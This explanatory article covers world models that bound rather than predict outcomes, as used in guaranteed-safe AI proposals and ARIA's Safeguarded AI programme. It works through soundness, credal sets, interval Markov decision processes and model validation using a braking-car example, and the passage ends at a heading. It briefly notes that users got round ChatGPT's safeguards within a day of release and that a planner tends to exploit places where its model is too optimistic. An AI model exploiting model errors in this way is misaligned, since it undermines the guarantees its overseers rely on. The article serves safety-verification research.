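# Validating World Models That Bound What Could Happen Instead of Predicting What Will

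## What is a bounding world model, and why do some AI safety proposals want one?

In AI safety, a world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's surroundings respond to its actions. Engineers use such models to check a plan before anyone carries it out. Usually the model is predictive, meaning that for each action it gives one outcome or one probability distribution over outcomes, and its makers judge it by how closely it matches what happens. A bounding model instead gives the set of every outcome, or every distribution, that its makers cannot rule out, and it is correct if the real one is in that set.

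Several proposals for provably safe AI call for bounding world models because if a plan does no harm under anything the model allows, and the model allows everything that can really happen, then the plan does no harm. The second condition is the hard one, since someone has to show that the model leaves out nothing that can really happen. A model broad enough to make that easy to show may allow so much that no plan is harmless in every case.

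### A car and an obstacle

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle comes into view 50 m ahead. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* from speed *v* stops after *v*²/2*a* metres. If a predictive model estimates the deceleration at 7 m/s², the predicted stopping distance is 400/14 ≈ 28.6 m. If a bounding model gives a range of 4 to 8 m/s², the stopping distance is between 25 and 50 m.

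The plan "brake now" is safe under both models, though the bounding model leaves no margin. The plan "wait one second, then brake" is safe only under the predictive model. The car covers 20 m in that second, so the predictive model has it stopping after 48.6 m, just short of the obstacle. Under the bounding model it needs between 45 and 70 m to stop, and in the worst case it hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h. Anyone who requires safety in every case the bounding model allows must reject waiting, even though it would be harmless on a good road.

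The envelope of a bounding model is the set of all behaviours it allows, which here is every stop at a constant deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s². An envelope is sound if it contains everything the real system can do *that matters for the safety claim*. An observation outside the envelope is called a violation, and some violations don't affect the claim. A car on fresh tyres might brake at 9 m/s² and stop in 22 m, which is a violation but is consistent with the claim that the car stops within 50 m. A stop at 3 m/s² on packed snow takes 67 m, which makes the claim false. For this obstacle, only the lower end of the interval has to be right. The upper end would matter for a claim about whether the car behind can stop in time.

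Width is how much the envelope allows beyond what can really happen. If cars on this road in fact always brake between 6 and 8 m/s², the stretch from 4 to 6 is width. An envelope is vacuous when it is so wide that no useful plan can pass. The envelope in the example is nearly vacuous, because lowering the bottom of the interval from 4 to 3.9 m/s² lengthens the worst stop to 51.3 m, and then even immediate braking fails. One-sided validation checks only that reality stays inside the envelope and ignores the width. By that standard, a measured stop at 5 m/s² is consistent with the bounding model, while the predictive model was wrong by more than 11 m. This doesn't settle whether a bound is easier to validate than a prediction, since track tests cover only the stops that somebody tried.

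### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of proposals. It starts from the limits of testing. Testers can find failures, but finding none is weak evidence about the inputs they never tried. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated over several months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Conclusions from even extensive testing depend on assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test. If they grow more aggressive once they are used to such cars, the inference no longer holds.

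The alternative has three components. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often a ceiling on the probability of harm. The world model describes what the AI system's actions lead to. The verifier is a procedure that proves a plan or controller meets the specification relative to the world model. For the car, the specification is "stops within 50 m", the world model is the interval from 4 to 8 m/s², and the verifier can be a line of algebra. Stopping distance falls as deceleration rises, so it is enough to check that the car stops in 400/8 = 50 m at 4 m/s². This check covers infinitely many cases, which no number of test drives could do.

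Some AI safety proposals include a world model because harm happens outside the AI system. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, an engineer could prove that a controller always sends the full-brake command when the camera reports an obstacle, but not that the car will stop in time, which also depends on the tyres and the road.

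The paper's Definition 3.1 requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, and adds in brackets "and – if feasible – conservatively overapproximated". An over-approximating model allows at least everything that can happen, which makes it a bounding model. Because of the words "if feasible", the definition prefers a bounding model but does not require one. The appendix formally defines a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. A footnote allows the set to always hold exactly one distribution, so a purely predictive model also qualifies.

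The authors rely on both standards. When they discuss having language models write the world model as a program, they name high predictive accuracy as the main difficulty. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That answer seems weaker for bounding than for predicting, because a planner can succeed with a model that is accurate only along its chosen path, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every path on which something goes wrong. Their second answer fits bounding better. They say that a model can and should represent its own uncertainty, and that the guarantee weakens as that uncertainty grows.

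They also rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would grant if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have proposed.
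- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

The two top levels of the ranking are bounding by construction, but the ranking as a whole does not sort predictive models from bounding ones. A sound abstraction is a simplified model whose permitted moves cover every move of the detailed one. The interval from 4 to 8 m/s² would be a sound abstraction of braking if every combination of rubber, temperature, water and road surface that the physics allows gave a figure inside it. Level 5 is the limiting case, an envelope that contains everything. Taken literally, it would support hardly any claim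 about a car, yet the authors place models that engineers build by hand, as they have for aircraft and self-driving-car controllers, on Level 4 or 5. One system can also mix levels, for example with Level 5 models of its sensors and weaker models of its social surroundings, for which the authors think such rigour is out of reach.

### People as sets of possibilities

The case for bounding is most persuasive when a world model has to include people, as many will. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, because such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They propose using nondeterminism in the computer science sense. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning probabilities to them, though any of the behaviours may itself be random. The verifier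 must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

When a pedestrian is standing on the kerb beside a car's lane, a predictive model has to give an accurate probability that this pedestrian will step out at this hour in front of this car. A bounding model instead allows her to stand still or step into the road at any moment, at any pace up to a run. Anyone can read and dispute that assumption, and it doesn't require a theory of how she makes decisions. The drawback is that the bounds are wide, so a car that must be safe against every pedestrian who might step out at any instant cannot pass a bus stop at normal speed.

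The paper's sketch of a self-driving system suggests that the authors see the difficulty. They expect its models of the road and the people on it to be stochastic and partly learned from data, which makes them closer to prediction. Models with weaker assumptions appear in connection with the backup system, which only has to maintain a smaller core of safety rules when the car leaves the scenarios it was designed for. Monitors check the main model's assumptions during the drive.

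### When the odds themselves are unknown

The interval from 4 to 8 m/s² comes with no probabilities attached, and assuming a uniform distribution gives different answers depending on which quantity is taken to be uniform. If every deceleration in the interval is equally likely, the chance of a deceleration below 5 m/s² is 25 per cent. A deceleration below 5 m/s² is the same event as a stop longer than 40 m, and if every stopping distance between 25 and 50 m is equally likely, the chance of that event is 40 per cent. There is no evidence for choosing one assumption over the other. Some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, nor even a natural standard of "uniform" from which to build one, and *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives this as the essential reason for keeping nondeterminism alongside probability.

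Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that cannot be given a single probability. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. In a standard example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, which is ordinary risk, but the chance of drawing green could be anything from zero to two thirds, which is Knightian uncertainty. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses the urn to introduce the two concepts that underlie most of the mathematics. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, used when the evidence does not single one out. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red one third and splits the rest in any way between green and blue. Formally, the set is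 also closed and convex, so any blend of two members is a member. The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the lower probability is the lowest. For green, these are two thirds and zero.

A cautious safety specification limits the upper probability of harm. If drawing green did harm and the limit were 50 per cent, the verifier would have to forbid the draw, even though the real chance of drawing green would be only one third if green and blue were evenly split.

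The braking interval can also be expressed as a credal set, the set of all distributions that keep the deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s². The upper probability of a stop longer than 40 m is then 1, because one distribution in the set puts all its weight on 4 m/s², and the upper probability of a stop longer than 50 m is 0. In general, a set of outcomes with no information about their odds corresponds to the credal set of all distributions over those outcomes.

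The envelope depends not only on the bounds but also on whether two unknown quantities are really the same unknown. Liell-Cock and Staton built a small programming language that names each source of ignorance. Choices with the same name share the same unknown probability, though their outcomes may still differ by chance. Giving two choices separate names can enlarge the credal set. For example, suppose two cars, one behind the other, are travelling at 20 m/s and brake at the same instant, each decelerating at somewhere between 4 and 8 m/s². If the unknown is the road surface, which they share, they stop in the same distance and need no gap. If the unknown is the state of each car's tyres, the front car may stop in 25 m and the rear car in 50 m, so they need a gap of 25 m.

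Plans that unfold over many steps need a further tool, the interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a step-by-step model in which an agent chooses an action in each state and chance picks the next state with fixed probabilities. In the interval version, each of those probabilities is known only to lie in an interval. Liell-Cock and Staton's example is a robot that must make two moves to cross a road, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The chance that it gets across in two attempts lies between 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A verifier could therefore prove that this chance is at least 0.3 but not that it is at least 0.5, though that may well be true.

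*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes that an ordinary Markov decision process is an interval Markov decision process in which every interval is a single value, so in this setting a predictive model is a bounding model of zero width. The intervals often come from finite data, since a few hundred trials can narrow a probability to a range but can't determine it exactly. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes that an opponent chooses the values within each range that are worst for the specification.

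The version of the definition in the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) requires every transition either to be impossible or to have a lower bound above zero, which keeps the computation tractable. This excludes transitions that might be impossible, such as one with a probability between 0 and 0.1. An action whose chance of success is between 0.01 and 0.1 will eventually succeed if it is retried indefinitely. If the chance is between 0 and 0.1, it may never succeed, and a proof that assumed otherwise would be wrong. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* does handle such intervals, but the verification problem becomes something like a game and needs a special class of automata.

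### The programme that set out to build them

The largest public attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. In the 2024 programme thesis, Dalrymple, then its director, proposed a "gatekeeper": AI components that would help people write a mathematical model of the deployment environment, search for proofs about an autonomous system relative to that model, and let the system act only within the proven limits. The models had to be good enough to serve as "ground truth" about the bounds of what might occur in that environment. Because the whole certificate would depend on the models, teams of humans had to audit them, and the modelling language had to be human-readable.

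For an early demonstration, Dalrymple looked for a field with a solid scientific consensus, adequate measurements and no extreme sensitivity to initial conditions, rather than one of the hardest environments. The difficulty in such a field is mostly that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. An envelope has a fair chance of being both sound and narrow in these fields, so success there would not have shown whether the same is possible in fields that fail his criteria.

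The programme has since changed course. It had planned to award £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning part of the work, but Dalrymple stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, he said that four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and that he now thought many of the capabilities he had meant to pay for would soon arrive by default. Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. Her revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, confirms the cancellation and moves the £18 million into tooling (modelling languages, proof infrastructure and interfaces). Ammann also gives a political reason for the change, which is that international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely in the near term. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient,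 with cybersecurity as the first priority.

The bounding idea survived the change, at least on paper. Ammann still wants an epistemic framework that hosts "both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty", and she places imprecise probabilistic models at the far end of the range of systems that the tools should one day handle. But software comes first, which matters more for anyone hoping to learn whether real environments can be bounded. When Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how to translate code from one language to another, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do. People can write much of that down from the definition of a programming language. No such document exists for a tyre on a wet road or for the pedestrian. Ammann names energy, transport and medical devices among the later targets, but the programme is due to end in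 late 2027.

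## When does safety in the model carry over to the real world?

A verifier proves that a plan is harmless in the model. For that proof to carry over to the real world, the model has to match the real system in a particular way, which Dalrymple and colleagues state in a footnote. They call a model a sound abstraction if *f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*, where *f* describes how the real system moves, *g* how the model moves, and *a* translates real states into model states. The formula reads from left to right. Any possible result of taking a real step and then translating must also be a possible result of translating first and then taking a model step.

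Suppose a model of the braking car records distance to the obstacle in bands of 10 m and speed in bands of 4 m/s, and moves in steps of half a second. A car 49 m from the obstacle at 19.5 m/s is in the model state "40–50 m, 16–20 m/s". If the road lets it brake at only 4 m/s², after half a second it is at 39.75 m and 17.5 m/s, which is in the state "30–40 m, 16–20 m/s". The model must therefore allow a step from the first state to the second. A model built from the middle of the bands (45 m and 18 m/s, with a deceleration of 6 m/s²) would allow only a step to "30–40 m, 12–16 m/s". It would be right about a typical car but still unsound, because the condition covers every real state that a model state represents.

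Computer scientists have long used this condition for programs and circuits. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) required an abstract model to allow every step the original system can take and to be able to start wherever the original can. They used such models to verify a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. The condition held by construction because they derived the model from the program's text, but nobody can derive a model of a road that way.

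### From one step to a whole drive

Write *h*(*x*) for the model state that stands for the real state *x*, and assume three things:

- Start: if the real system can start in *x*, the model can start in *h*(*x*).
- Step: if the real system can go from *x* to *x′*, the model can go from *h*(*x*) to *h*(*x′*).
- Label: if *x* is harmful, the model labels *h*(*x*) harmful.

Then if no trajectory of the model reaches a harmful state, no real trajectory does. For any real trajectory *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the start assumption makes *h*(*x*₀) a valid start state in the model. If the model can reach *h*(*x*ₖ), the step assumption lets it move to *h*(*x*ₖ₊₁), so by induction *h*(*x*₀), *h*(*x*₁), …, *h*(*x*ₙ) is a trajectory of the model. If *x*ₙ were harmful, the label assumption would make *h*(*x*ₙ) harmful too, contradicting the premise that no trajectory of the model reaches a harmful state.

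The label assumption is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with how well the model describes motion. Suppose the model records only the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, and the real car swerves, mounts the pavement, hits a pedestrian and stops 12 m short. Every step of the model can be right, yet it labels the final state safe because the car is stationary and 12 m from the obstacle. Harm can also occur between two steps. At 20 m/s and half a second per step, a car travels 10 m between recorded positions, enough to drive across a pedestrian crossing. Labelling too many states harmful only widens the bound, but leaving out one harmful state invalidates the proof.

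The assumption about the starting state also needs evidence about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from the laws of physics. For the car, the model has to cover whatever state the tyres are in when the obstacle appears.

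The footnote's formula has a gap because its translation *a*, which maps each real state to a set of model states, can map a real state to the empty set. A real state with no counterpart in the model then meets the condition automatically, since the empty set is a subset of every set. For example, if the model has no state for a car that has rolled onto its roof, a real car could roll over without violating the formula. A modeller has to add the requirement that every real state the system can reach has at least one counterpart in the model.

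A single real step that the model doesn't allow breaks the induction, so the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for that hour is about 96.5 per cent, which is poor for a car. The error rate ε also has to hold on the paths the AI actually takes. A planner that searches for plans that look good in the model will tend to find places where the model is too optimistic, and an error rate measured on ordinary drives does not cover those.

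### Which claims carry over

"Harm never happens" is a claim about every trajectory, so if it holds for a set of trajectories, it also holds for any smaller set within it. The same goes for any other claim of the form "on every path, …", including claims about order, such as "on every path, the car slows down before it turns". Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen state that, for finite systems in which every state has a next step, the model can match the real system step for step if and only if every claim of this kind that holds in the model also holds in reality. Step-for-step matching is therefore necessary for all such claims to carry over, though a single claim may carry over under a weaker condition.

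A failure in the model doesn't prove that the real system is unsafe because, as Clarke and colleagues note, a claim that is false of the abstract model may be true of the original. In the model with the coarse bands, some cars in "40–50 m, 16–20 m/s" are still above 16 m/s after half a second of braking, so the model must allow a step to "30–40 m, 16–20 m/s". For the same reason it must allow a step from there to "20–30 m, 16–20 m/s", and so on. The model doesn't record where in the speed band the car was, so it includes a trajectory in which the car brakes all the way to the obstacle and still hits it at more than 16 m/s. No real car that brakes at 4 m/s² or more does that. As a result, even "brake now" fails in this model, though it passed when the model was a formula for the stopping distance. Narrower bands would remove the false trajectory but require more computation.

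The guarantee that harm has probability at most *p* also carries over, under a probabilistic version of the step condition. The model now assigns a credal set to each state and action, and the real distribution over next states, translated into model states, must belong to that set. Fix a controller that acts only on what the model represents. Let *W*(*k*, *x*) be the real probability of harm within *k* steps from *x*, and let *V*(*k*, *m*) be the highest probability of harm within *k* steps from the model state *m*, over every choice of distributions that the model allows. Then *W*(*k*, *x*) ≤ *V*(*k*, *h*(*x*)), by induction on *k*. For *k* = 0, this is the label assumption. For *k* + 1 steps, the real probability is the average of *W*(*k*, *x′*) over the possible next states *x′*, which is at most the average of *V*(*k*, *h*(*x′*)) by the result for *k* steps. The model allows the translated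 distribution over next states, so this second average is at most the worst case, *V*(*k* + 1, *h*(*x*)).

As before, the condition applies to each real state, not to an average over many. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated automatic braking with a detector that is more likely to notice an obstacle as the car gets closer. The probability of detection is 0.38 at 40 m and 0.62 at 30 m. If a model treats the whole stretch from 30 to 40 m as one state, plenty of data will give a narrow interval around the average of about 0.5, which excludes the true value at both ends. They therefore widened each interval by an estimate of how much the probability changes within the stretch. With the widening, the computed range of safety probabilities contained the simulated frequency of safety for every stretch length they tried,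 whereas without it the range did so only when the stretches were very short.

Hidden conditions cause the same error on a larger scale. Suppose a detector finds the obstacle in half of all camera frames. If the frames are independent, it misses ten in a row less than once in a thousand approaches. If instead it works perfectly in clear weather and not at all in fog, and half the days are foggy, it misses all ten on half of all approaches. A model that gives each frame a detection probability of 0.5 gets the average right but underestimates this risk. To be sound, it must either include fog in its states or allow every detection probability from 0 to 1.

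### What the controller can enforce

The property "a way to shut down exists" does not carry over from a bounding model to the real world. It requires only that *some* trajectory lead to a halt, and a bounding model may contain trajectories that reality lacks. If the modeller cannot tell whether a car's emergency brake works, a bounding model allows both possibilities. It therefore contains a trajectory on which the brake stops the car, even if the real brake rusted solid years ago. The more possibilities the model allows for the brake, the less that trajectory shows about whether the real car can stop.

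Safety arguments need claims about what a controller can bring about, whatever its surroundings do. For example, the backup system that Dalrymple and colleagues propose has to be able to bring a car to a safe state, because nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

The footnote's formula has no symbol for the controller's actions. If an engineer builds one controller into *f* and *g*, the guarantee covers only that controller. The engineer can instead require the step condition separately for each action, so that the model allows whatever the real car can do after the same action. The guarantee then covers every controller that chooses among those actions.

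The braking interval shows what goes wrong if a model doesn't preserve the actions. On the road, the driver presses the pedal and the surface determines the deceleration, which is between 4 and 8 m/s². A modeller could mistakenly let the controller choose the deceleration from that interval. Both models allow exactly the same stops, but in the mistaken one the controller can wait a second and then brake at 8 m/s². The verifier therefore accepts waiting, which it should reject because the road may allow only 4 m/s².

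*Alternating Refinement Relations*, a 1998 paper by Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, works out what to require instead. One of its examples has the same structure as the two readings of the interval. Two processes each control one variable and can switch it from false to true. In a variant, one process sets both variables as long as both are false. Both systems can go through the same sequences of states, so comparing their possible behaviours doesn't reveal that, in the variant, the other process has lost the power to switch its own variable at the start.

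Their remedy, alternating simulation, takes the form of a game between a challenger and a defender. Applied to a world model, each round has four moves:

1. The challenger picks something the controller can do in the model.
2. The defender picks something the controller can do in reality to match it.
3. The challenger picks a way for the real surroundings to respond.
4. The defender picks a response that the model allows, and it must lead to a state with the same labels as the real one.

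If the defender always has a move, the controller can enforce in reality whatever it can enforce in the model. Alur and colleagues prove this for claims in a logic that expresses what some parts of a system can guarantee no matter what the rest does. Because of the order of the moves, the model must include everything the surroundings can really do and nothing the controller can't really do. It may give the surroundings extra behavior and leave out some of the controller's abilities. The careless model fails at the defender's first move, because the real driver has no command that guarantees 8 m/s².

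An algorithm can check alternating simulation between two finite systems in polynomial time, but it needs a complete list of each system's moves. Engineers have both lists for a circuit and its specification. For a car, they have a good list of the controller's commands but no list of everything that can happen on the road, so the controller's half of the comparison is much easier to establish.

### Conservative with respect to which harm?

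Engineers often make a model conservative by replacing an unknown quantity with its worst value. When a car brakes for an obstacle ahead, the worst deceleration in the interval is 4 m/s². Suppose a second car follows 20 m behind at the same speed, both drivers brake at the same instant, and the second car manages only 4 m/s². If the model fixes the front car's deceleration at the supposedly cautious 4 m/s², both cars travel 50 m, the gap stays at 20 m, and the verifier finds no collision. But if the front car really brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, which leaves the second car only 45 m of the 50 m it needs, and they collide.

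The worst value for the car behind is therefore 8 m/s², and no single value is the worst case for both harms. A model that keeps the whole interval covers both, which is one reason to use sets instead of pessimistic point estimates.

The worst case can lie inside the interval. Suppose the car, which is 4.5 m long, starts to brake 40 m from the line where a cyclist will cross 3.5 seconds later. At 8 m/s² the car stops 15 m short of the line. At 4 m/s² its rear bumper clears the line after about 3.3 seconds, just before the cyclist arrives. At 4.8 m/s² its nose is 0.6 m over the line at 3.5 seconds, and the two collide. A verifier that tested only 4 and 8 m/s² would approve the plan. Testing one end was enough for the stationary obstacle, but where harm depends on timing, the verifier has to search the whole interval.

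### Three claims of different strength

"This model is conservative" can mean three different things, and they ask for different evidence.

The strongest claim is that the envelope contains all behaviour, in every respect the model represents. To support it, a validator has to check both ends of every range, and any violation refutes it, even the harmless stop at 9 m/s² on fresh tyres. If the envelope does contain all behaviour, the model can also be used to check for harms that nobody considered when it was built. The Aachen result guarantees that every claim about all paths carries over to the real world, as long as the model's labels can express it. For example, an engineer who later becomes concerned about the car behind can reuse the model unchanged.

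A weaker claim is that the envelope contains all behaviour that matters for a given safety claim, which is the meaning of "sound" used so far. Validators can then concentrate their tests where a violation would do damage, which for the stationary obstacle means slippery roads and worn tyres. The model can also be simpler. Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik observe in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking* that the size of the smallest usable abstraction depends on which properties it has to preserve, so a model that has to preserve fewer can be smaller. However, validators also have to prove that the ignored behaviour is irrelevant, and do so again for each new harm. The proof takes one line of algebra for the obstacle, but for the cyclist neither end of the interval is safe to ignore.

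The weakest claim that safety carries over covers one controller and one probability. Cleaveland and colleagues call a system model conservative if the lowest probability of safety it gives does not exceed the real system's probability of safety. A model can meet this definition and be wrong about everything else. Suppose that in the model, the camera's missed detections cause collisions in 5 per cent of cases, while in reality the camera is excellent and worn brakes cause collisions in 3 per cent of cases. The bound holds. If engineers then improve how the controller handles missed detections, the model's figure might drop to 1 per cent while the real one stays near 3, and the bound would fail.

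Validating the weakest claim directly means running the controller many times and counting the collisions. This measures the controller's failure rate, and the result would be the same if there were no model. It also takes a lot of driving. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one failure per million miles takes about three million miles without a failure, because a car with exactly that rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of driving one million miles without failing. Each new controller has to be tested from the start.

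Cleaveland and colleagues reach the weakest claim in a different way. They require their model of the car's motion to contain every real next state, estimate intervals for the detector at each distance, and combine the two. They need data on detections and misses, which are far more common than collisions, and the same detector data could be reused for a different braking rule. But their proof assumes that the intervals are widened enough to cover the real change in detection probability within each stretch of road. They estimate that change by fitting a standard S-shaped curve to the data. They report that the assumption largely held in their case studies and leave its theoretical investigation to future work. The simulated detector in the synthetic test followed exactly such a curve, so that test was unlikely to show the assumption to be false. To validate their bound for one controller,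 someone would have to check that the motion model contains every real next state and that the intervals contain the real detection probabilities.

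## How can an envelope of possible behaviour be tested against a real system?

An envelope is a claim about everything a system can do, so a single observation outside it refutes the claim, but observations inside it can never prove it. Smith and Doyle (1992) wrote in *Model Validation* that "strictly speaking it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". Engineers want a model that describes all of a system's behaviour, but they can only check it against the behaviour they have recorded. For example, one stop at 3 m/s² would refute the braking interval from 4 to 8 m/s², but a thousand stops at 5 m/s² would not rule out a later stop outside it.

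Tests can still expose a wrong envelope, and a long run of passes puts an upper limit on how often violations occur in similar conditions. But deciding whether a recording shows a violation takes some work, because instruments have errors and nobody measures many of the quantities that a bounding model limits.

### Could any allowed disturbance have produced the data?

Control engineers faced this problem in robust control, the design of controllers that must work for a whole set of systems. A robust control model has a nominal part, which is the engineer's best description of the system, and two unknowns. One is a disturbance *w*, such as noise or wind, whose total energy is limited. The other is a perturbation Δ, which represents dynamics the engineer left out and can amplify a signal by no more than a set factor. The envelope is the set of all outputs the nominal part can produce for any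 *w* and Δ within their limits.

An experiment yields a known input *u* and a measured output *y*. Smith and Doyle ask whether any *w* and Δ within the limits would have produced exactly *y* from *u*. The test has three steps:

1. Keep Δ within its limit and let *w* be as large as necessary.
2. Find the smallest *w* that reproduces the measured output exactly.
3. Compare it with the limit on *w*. If even the smallest one is too large, the experiment has invalidated the model.

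Suppose the car's measured stopping distance can be wrong by up to 1 m. A measured stop of 52 m invalidates the interval from 4 to 8 m/s², because even at 4 m/s², the lowest deceleration the model allows, the error would have to be 2 m. A measured stop of 50.8 m does not, since a deceleration of 4 m/s² and an error of 0.8 m would account for it. But the car may really have braked at 3.9 m/s² and needed 51.3 m, with the instrument reading half a metre short. That car would have hit the obstacle, yet the model passes the test. Smith and Doyle warn that the *w* and Δ found in this way need not correspond to anything physical. A generous allowance for measurement error can therefore hide a dangerous violation, so measurements need to be most precise near the end of the interval on which the safety claim depends.

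The division between noise and perturbation is also partly a choice. Smith and Doyle point out that an engineer can attribute the whole mismatch between the nominal model and the data to either one. Both resulting models fit the data, but they support different safety claims. In a linear model, a perturbation can make a stable system unstable, but added noise cannot. An engineer who attributes everything to noise therefore gets a model that fits every recording but cannot represent a loss of stability.

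Smith and Doyle calculate the smallest disturbance needed to explain the data separately at each frequency and add up the energy. If the total is above the limit, no allowed disturbance explains the data. If the total is below the limit, the model may still be unable to explain the data, because the perturbations found at separate frequencies may not combine into one that responds only to past inputs. A model can therefore pass this test when an exact test would reject it.

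*A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) works directly with measurements over time and reduces validation to linear programming or convex feasibility problems, for which good algorithms exist. *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation* (Smith and Dullerud) quotes one of its conditions. Suppose the uncertainty Δ is linear, may change over time, and has a gain of at most γ. Then some such Δ could have turned a recorded signal *z* into a recorded signal *v* if and only if, at every moment, the sum of the squares of *v* so far is at most γ² times the same sum for *z*.

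For the car, let *z* be a commanded deceleration of 6 m/s² in each of four time steps, and let *v* be the shortfall. With γ = 1/3, the shortfall can be 2 m/s² in every step, which looks like an interval of 4 to 8 m/s² for the actual deceleration. But the condition limits the sum of squared shortfalls, which may reach 4 after one step, 8 after two, 12 after three and 16 after four. A shortfall of 4 m/s² in the first step breaks the condition, because its square is 16. The same shortfall in the fourth step satisfies it if the first three steps had none. The car could then brake at only 2 m/s² in that step, which the interval does not allow. Engineers who translate a bound from one form into another have to check that they are still testing the same envelope.

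When the limits on the unknowns are more complicated, the exact question can become too hard to compute. Smith and Dullerud instead have a computer search for a proof that no allowed disturbance fits the data. Finding a proof shows that the model is wrong, but failing to find one could mean either that the model fits or that the search was too weak. Smith and Dullerud say that data "corroborate" a model only if some allowed disturbance reproduces them, and that later experiments may still invalidate the model.

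### Does each recorded trajectory stay inside the computed set?

Roboticists often use a more direct check called reachset conformance. A model's reachable set at a given time is the set of all outputs it could produce at that time, for a given initial state and given inputs. A test case consists of an initial state, the inputs, and the real system's measured outputs at recorded times. To check it, engineers start the model from the same state, feed it the same inputs, compute its reachable set at each recorded time, and see whether the measured output lies inside.

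*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines a model as reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains the real system's reachable set at every time step in every possible test case. The paper cites a theorem that this is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to transfer from the model to the real system. Proving safety then means showing that the model's reachable sets never touch the unsafe region, as *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains. Engineers cannot compute the reachable set of a real machine, so they use recorded measurements instead. With finitely many samples, they can check conformance for those samples but cannot prove it in general.

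For the car braking from 20 m/s, the model allows these distances from the point where braking starts:

| Time | Distance the model allows | Recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16 to 18 m | 16 m |
| 2 s | 24 to 32 m | 27 m |
| 3 s | 25 to 42 m | 33 m |
| 5 s | 25 to 50 m | 33.25 m |

Every measurement in the recorded run is inside the reachable set. The car braked at 8 m/s² for one second, crossed a patch of ice where it managed only 2 m/s² for another second, and then braked at 8 m/s² again. Braking at 2 m/s² is outside the envelope, but the check does not detect this because hard braking in the first second kept the car within the reachable set while it crossed the ice. If the ice had come first, the car would have covered 19 m in the first second, which is a violation, and if it had then braked at 4 m/s², it would have needed 59.5 m in total to stop. Testing conformance over all possible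 test cases would rule this model out, but testing it only over the recorded runs does not.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) compares this check with two stricter ones. Trace conformance requires a single run of the model to match all the measurements in a test case. The icy run fails because only a steady deceleration of 8 m/s² puts the car at 16 m after one second, and that would put it at 24 m after two. Simulation conformance requires the model to be able to get from each measured state to the next. The icy run fails this too, because no deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s² takes the car from its state at one second to its state at two. Simulation conformance tests the step assumption on which the induction from single steps to whole drives depends, but it requires engineers to measure the full state, here speed as well as position, and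 not only the outputs.

How engineers will use the model determines which check is enough. If every obstacle appears when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the test runs include ice everywhere it can occur, checking positions is enough to support the claim that the car stops within 50 m. If a planner will use the model from other speeds and in other situations, the tests should cover single steps, because the planner will combine steps in orders that no test run contained.

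### After a violation

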